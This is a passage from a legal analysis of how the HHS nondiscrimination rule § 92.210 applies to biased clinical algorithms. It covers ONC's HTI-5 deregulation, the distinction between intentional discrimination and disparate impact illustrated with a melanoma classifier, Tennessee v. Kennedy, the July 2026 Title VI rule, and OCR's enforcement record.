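Shachar and Gerke asked for a safe harbor for clinicians and for standards developed with the FDA. The final rule contains neither, although its reasonable efforts standard offers some of the same protection as a safe harbor. Under that standard, OCR counts a documented process in an organization's favor and expects less of small organizations. In its explanation of § 92.210, OCR attributed these changes to public comments and the available research in general, and not to the Viewpoint, which appeared after the comment period had closed.

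OCR listed one commenter's proposal of a safe harbor for tools used as intended, but did not address it by name. It replied that each covered entity must comply independently, and did not mention "finger pointing," the reason the National Health Law Program gave. Whether a covered entity used the tool as intended is instead one of the four factors OCR may consider. This is much weaker protection than a safe harbor, because a doctor can't know in advance how much the factor will count, and OCR did not promise that following the AMA framework or any other guidelines would suffice.

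Another commenter wanted physicians to be liable only when a reasonable physician would have known that the algorithm was likely to discriminate. OCR did not adopt this limit either, but it used similar words to explain when a covered entity should seek more information.

Many commenters suggested that covered entities should share liability with the creators of algorithms, and one wanted strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for manufacturers alone. OCR answered that a provider's liability does not depend on a developer's. A developer that is a covered entity, such as a hospital that builds its own model, has the same duties as any other covered entity. OCR declined to impose strict liability on anyone. For ordinary software vendors, the rule kept the division of responsibility that Shachar and Gerke had objected to.

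OCR promised to keep engaging with the FDA and pointed to the agency's draft guidance on AI devices and its work with private partners on uniform guidelines for bias. It did not announce joint standards that a doctor could use to check a tool. It also warned that FDA-approved devices can become discriminatory in use, so a covered entity can't treat FDA approval as proof of compliance.

### Developer transparency and HTI-5

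The closest match to the developer standards Shachar and Gerke wanted came from another part of HHS, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic health record software. ONC's HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, set requirements for "decision support interventions," such as alerts and risk scores. Developers had to meet them by the end of 2024, according to HIMSS's *Decision Support Interventions Criterion for Certified Health IT* (2023).

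The rule required certified software that offered a predictive tool to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. As Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains, these included who built and paid for the tool, its intended population, the data used to train it, its known risks, and how well it performed. People often call such a summary a "model card." Developers also had to apply risk management to the tools.

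OCR relied on these disclosures, writing that they would "work in tandem" with § 92.210 because a covered entity could learn from the developer whether a tool relied on race or another protected trait. The arrangement applied only to certified software and the tools supplied with it, but a small practice could receive the same model card as a large hospital without negotiating for it.

ONC has now withdrawn the requirement. According to the summary in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the proposal for its HTI-5 rule would have removed 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria, revised seven, and ended the model card requirements. ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

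ONC released the final rule on October 26, 2026. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that it cut only 14 criteria and revised seven. The rule removed the model card requirement, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. It takes effect 60 days after its publication on October 28, except for some parts that take effect on January 1, 2027.

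In the final text, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC argues that lighter requirements will give developers more time for what providers need and bring more competitors into the market. A practice might then be able to choose a vendor that discloses more, but switching record software to learn about one risk score is a lot to ask. The complaint about clinical utility may be fair if few doctors read the model cards. For § 92.210, though, only one person in the organization would have needed to look up the inputs once and record them.

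HTI-5 changes what developers must do to obtain certification but does not change § 92.210. Covered entities must still make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use protected traits, and OCR still expects them to ask the developer when they have reason for concern, but the certification program will no longer require developers to have that information available. A large hospital can require disclosure in its contract, but a small practice will again have to rely on what the vendor chooses to publish, which is close to the position Shachar and Gerke described in 2023. OCR could expect less of small practices for this reason, but that would not help a patient who receives a wrong score.

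The health sector also wanted more federal help. In June 2026, HHS officials reported on responses to a broad request for information about AI, in which the sector asked the department to coordinate its AI strategy across agencies and help evaluate AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*).

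## Intent, unequal effects and what the rule can still reach

Final § 92.210 bans discrimination through patient care decision support tools but doesn't settle whether a covered entity can violate the ban unintentionally. American civil rights law recognizes both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, and a biased tool may violate only the second standard.

Intentional discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, with or without hostility. A hospital that knowingly applies one formula to Black patients and another to everyone else is classifying by race, even if it believes it has a good medical reason. But the trait has to be a reason for the treatment. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court required proof that a decision-maker acted at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

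Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms a protected group disproportionately and without adequate justification. The complainant does not have to prove a motive, but must first show that the practice causes the disparity. An unequal result is not automatically unlawful, and the organization can answer that the practice serves a legitimate need. The complainant can then reply that a less harmful alternative would serve that need about as well.

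OCR gave examples of both in HHS's *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter it sent to covered entities ten days before the change of administration. A hospital that still used the race-adjusted kidney formula had to make reasonable efforts to ensure that patients entered as "Black" got the referrals they would have got as "non-Black." This suggests a simple check, changing only the entry for race and seeing whether the result changes. The letter's other example, the pulse oximeter, has no entry for race. Its inflated readings for patients of color are an unequal effect of a device that staff use the same way on everyone.

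### The mole classifier under each standard

Suppose a clinic's classifier catches 90 of every 100 melanomas on light skin but only 60 of every 100 on dark skin. The developer trained the classifier on the photographs available, and the clinic bought it because it was accurate overall.

A Black patient whose melanoma the software missed would probably lose a claim of intentional discrimination, because the clinic ran the same software on every patient. Even if the clinic later read about the problem and kept the software to save money, it would have acted in spite of the harm to dark-skinned patients, not because of it. The patient would need further evidence, such as proof that the clinic bought a corrected version for its branch in a white suburb but refused the same version, at the same price, for its branch in a Black neighborhood.

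Under disparate impact, the patient could begin with the miss rates of 10 and 40 percent. The clinic might reply that the nearest dermatologist has a four-month waiting list and that the tool finds cancers nobody would otherwise see. The patient could then point to a competing product with broader training data, or to a policy of never dismissing a changing mole on a negative result alone. The outcome would depend on whether those alternatives were practical. This standard fits the classifier's fault much better, although a single patient could hardly compile the miss rates without help from researchers or OCR.

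### From Title VI to Section 1557

Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so the limits of Title VI matter. The leading case is *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), in which a woman challenged Alabama's policy of giving its driver's license test only in English. Department of Justice (2025) rulemaking sets out the Supreme Court's reasoning. Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination. Federal agencies had also written regulations against unequal effects, which forbade conduct the statute allowed. Private people can sue to enforce the statute, but not regulations that go beyond it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the regulations were valid, so federal agencies could still enforce them.

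Courts have disagreed about whether Section 1557 lets patients bring disparate-impact suits despite *Sandoval*. The statute refers to the "ground prohibited under" each of the older laws and to their enforcement mechanisms. In *Rumble v. Fairview Health Services* (2015), a federal trial court in Minnesota thought Congress probably meant to create a single standard for health care, whatever the patient's protected trait. Otherwise, a Black woman harmed by one algorithm might have to meet different tests for race and sex. OCR similarly said in 2016 that patients could bring disparate-impact suits on any of the grounds, but HHS abandoned that position in 2020.

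The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the single standard in *Doe v. BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee* (2019). It held that the standard for a Section 1557 claim comes from the statute that covers the protected trait at issue. On that reading, a patient suing over racial bias in the mole classifier has to prove intent, just as under Title VI. Only OCR could then enforce Section 1557 against unintended racial bias.

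### What *Tennessee v. Kennedy* removed

On October 22, 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*. In July 2024, two days before the rule took effect, the court had already blocked HHS from enforcing those parts. It held that HHS had exceeded its authority by reading Title IX, as Section 1557 incorporates it, to prohibit discrimination based on gender identity.

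HHS published a notice of the decision in the Federal Register on June 2, 2026. From the Section 1557 rule, the notice lists parts of §§ 92.8, 92.10, 92.101, 92.206 and 92.207, and all of § 92.208. The court voided these provisions only to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. Section 92.210 isn't on the list, and the notice confirms that the rest of the 2024 rule remains in force. In its June 1 announcement, HHS said that OCR would keep enforcing what was left of the rule's ban on sex discrimination, and that its protections for the other five traits, including race and disability, were unaffected.

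The decision narrows § 92.210 slightly. OCR can no longer rely on the voided definition of sex discrimination to pursue a hospital for using a tool that gives transgender patients worse results because of their gender identity. Treating such a case as disability discrimination has also become harder, because HHS has since issued a rule that weakens disability protections for people with gender dysphoria, according to the National Women's Law Center's *NWLC on Trump-Vance Administration’s Final HHS Rule Weakening Disability Nondiscrimination Protections* (2026).

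### The July 2026 Title VI rule

The larger change came on July 24, 2026, when OCR removed disparate-impact liability from HHS's Title VI regulations. LeadingAge (2026), an association of nonprofit providers of aging services, explains that the rule took effect immediately and that OCR issued it without first asking for public comment. OCR deleted the ban on "criteria or methods of administration" that have a discriminatory effect by race, color or national origin. HHS's predecessor had adopted that ban in December 1964, five months after Congress passed Title VI.

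The rule follows Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible." It also follows a similar Justice Department rule of December 2025. HHS said it would have acted even without the order. In its announcement, HHS argued that the old provisions went beyond the statute and gave organizations an incentive to make decisions by race in order to reduce their legal risk. OCR's director, Paula Stannard, said HHS would not pressure doctors and hospitals "to sort people by race to satisfy a statistic."

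That worry is partly justified for algorithms, since a separate cut-off for Black patients would sort people by race. Retraining the classifier on more varied photographs would not, nor would checking every patient who has an oximeter reading for other signs of trouble breathing. The Justice Department also objected that organizations may not know about an unintended disparity unless they pay to investigate. Shachar and Gerke had a similar concern about small practices, but they wanted to give users standards and protect those who followed them, while HHS removed the Title VI liability altogether.

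Critics dispute the legal premise. Rosenbaum (2026), a health law scholar writing about the Justice Department's rule, points out that Title VI prohibits "discrimination" and does not contain the word "intentional." The officials who wrote the first regulations, within months of the law's passage, understood it to cover unequal effects. Their reading is good evidence of how people understood the law in 1964, but the Supreme Court said in *Sandoval* that the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination, and lower courts must follow that decision. Rosenbaum's stronger point is that *Sandoval* left the regulations in place.

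The National Health Law Program warns in *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections* that discriminatory effects in health care will become harder to identify, prevent and remedy. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025) called the immediate effect of the Justice Department's rule "more academic than practical," since private plaintiffs already couldn't sue and the department already had a policy of not pursuing such cases. But that policy is itself a problem for a patient with a missed melanoma. If *Sandoval* prevents the patient from suing and OCR won't act on unequal effects, nobody can bring the claim under Title VI.

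HHS kept one use for statistics. OCR will consider disparities, along with other evidence, when deciding whether discrimination was intentional. The classifier's miss rates could therefore prompt an investigation, but on their own they suggest poor training data at least as much as intent. They would be stronger evidence of intent alongside an email showing that a manager chose the tool because of whom it would miss.

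### Whether the change carries over to race claims under § 92.210

HHS amended its Title VI regulations but did not change § 92.210. In its July announcement, HHS didn't mention Section 1557 or clinical tools, and it doesn't appear to have said publicly how the amendment affects them. Seven weeks before the announcement, it had promised to keep enforcing the Section 1557 rule.

The case for applying the Title VI change to Section 1557 begins with the statute. If Section 1557 borrows its race ban from Title VI, and Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, then § 92.210 can't prohibit more than that. The court in *Tennessee v. Kennedy* reasoned similarly about sex when it tied Section 1557 to Title IX. The Section 1557 rule also refers directly to HHS's Title VI regulations, since § 92.101(b) requires recipients to comply with their specific prohibitions. Those included a ban on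 discriminatory effects until July 2026, when it was deleted, so § 92.101(b) now refers to regulations without that ban.

On the other side, LeadingAge reads the July changes as "limited just to Title VI." Congress gave HHS separate power to write rules under Section 1557(c). HHS cited that power when it issued the 2024 rule but has not used it to change § 92.210, whose ban on discrimination still has the wording it had when OCR discussed the pulse oximeter as a source of risk. Rosenbaum calls disparate impact a core feature of Section 1557. A court could also follow *Rumble* and read "ground" to mean the trait, such as race, rather than the whole body of law that goes with it.

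The duties to identify and mitigate don't necessarily support this side, because they make sense even if "discrimination" means only intentional discrimination. It may sound odd to require a hospital to look for its own intentional discrimination, but a doctor may not know that a laboratory's formula contains race. A doctor who finds out and keeps using it is knowingly treating patients differently by race.

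The argument for carrying the change over seems stronger in court, at least where judges follow the Sixth Circuit. In practice, OCR may settle the question before any judge does. The executive order also told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact provisions in any statute or regulation, so the present OCR is unlikely to bring a case over unintended racial bias, even if § 92.210 permits it.

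If race claims require intent, § 92.210 still covers the race-adjusted kidney formula and other tools that take race as an input. It would largely stop covering the mole classifier, the oximeter and the 2019 care management algorithm. Hospitals that use race to help underserved patients may face more risk than before. In 2022 HHS accepted that race could be a suitable variable for reducing disparities, but the July rule deleted a provision that let recipients give special consideration to race when their programs weren't adequately serving a group.

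### Disability, age and sex

The July rule doesn't change the standards for the other traits, and disabled patients have the firmest protection against unintended harm. A hospital may have to modify its procedures for a disabled patient whether or not anyone meant to exclude that person. In its 2025 letter, OCR gave the example of a crisis flowchart that doesn't allow for the extra time a disabled patient may need to respond to treatment. Courts still disagree about broader claims. The Sixth Circuit held in the BlueCross case that Section 504, the disability law behind Section 1557, doesn't cover disparate impact. In *Doe v. CVS Pharmacy* (2020), the Ninth Circuit let patients with HIV proceed with a claim that a neutral drug benefit had denied them meaningful access to their medication.

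On August 31, 2026, the federal government and three states asked a court to void the provisions of the Section 504 regulations on integrating disabled people into the community. According to the National Health Law Program's *Statement of National Disability Organizations on the Department of Justice’s Proposed Resolution* (2026), the proposal would leave the other parts of the 2024 Section 504 rule in place, so it shouldn't affect a claim about a triage score.

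HHS's regulations under the Age Discrimination Act cover effects as well as intent, but they allow many uses of age that serve a program's normal operation. Using age in a risk calculator for a sound clinical reason would usually be allowed. The law treats sex more like race, because Congress modeled Title IX on Title VI. In *Briscoe v. Health Care Service Corporation* (2017), a federal trial court in Illinois rejected a disparate-impact claim for sex under Section 1557. If a tool trained mostly on men missed a woman's heart attack, she might have as much trouble suing as the patient with the missed melanoma.

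### The enforcement record

No OCR enforcement action or lawsuit based on § 92.210 appears to have become public by early December 2026, 29 months after the general ban took effect and 19 months after the duties to identify and mitigate did. OCR may have resolved complaints without announcing them, and patients rarely know which tool influenced their care. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) suggested that the "know or should know" standard might provide a basis for investigations into implicit bias in these tools, but there is no public sign that OCR has used it that way.

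OCR has been active on other matters. On September 8, 2026, HHS announced its findings against Duke's medical school in a case about admissions. The same day, HHS (2026) announced an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over communication with a deaf patient in its emergency department. Neither case gives hospitals any guidance on algorithms.

The 2025 letter remains OCR's most detailed advice on § 92.210 since the rule itself. In January 2026, OCR withdrew several older guidance documents that, according to HHS (2026), no longer represented the department's views or no longer applied. PRIA's *HHS Ditches Outdated Civil Rights Docs for Simpler Rules* (2026), an online summary of the withdrawal notice, lists documents on foster care, COVID-19 vaccines and religious objections, but not the letter on AI. A hospital can still use the letter's practical suggestions, such as asking vendors about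 inputs and auditing how tools perform. Its advice on the oximeter is a less reliable guide to what OCR will enforce, because it concerns an unequal racial effect that may be unintended.
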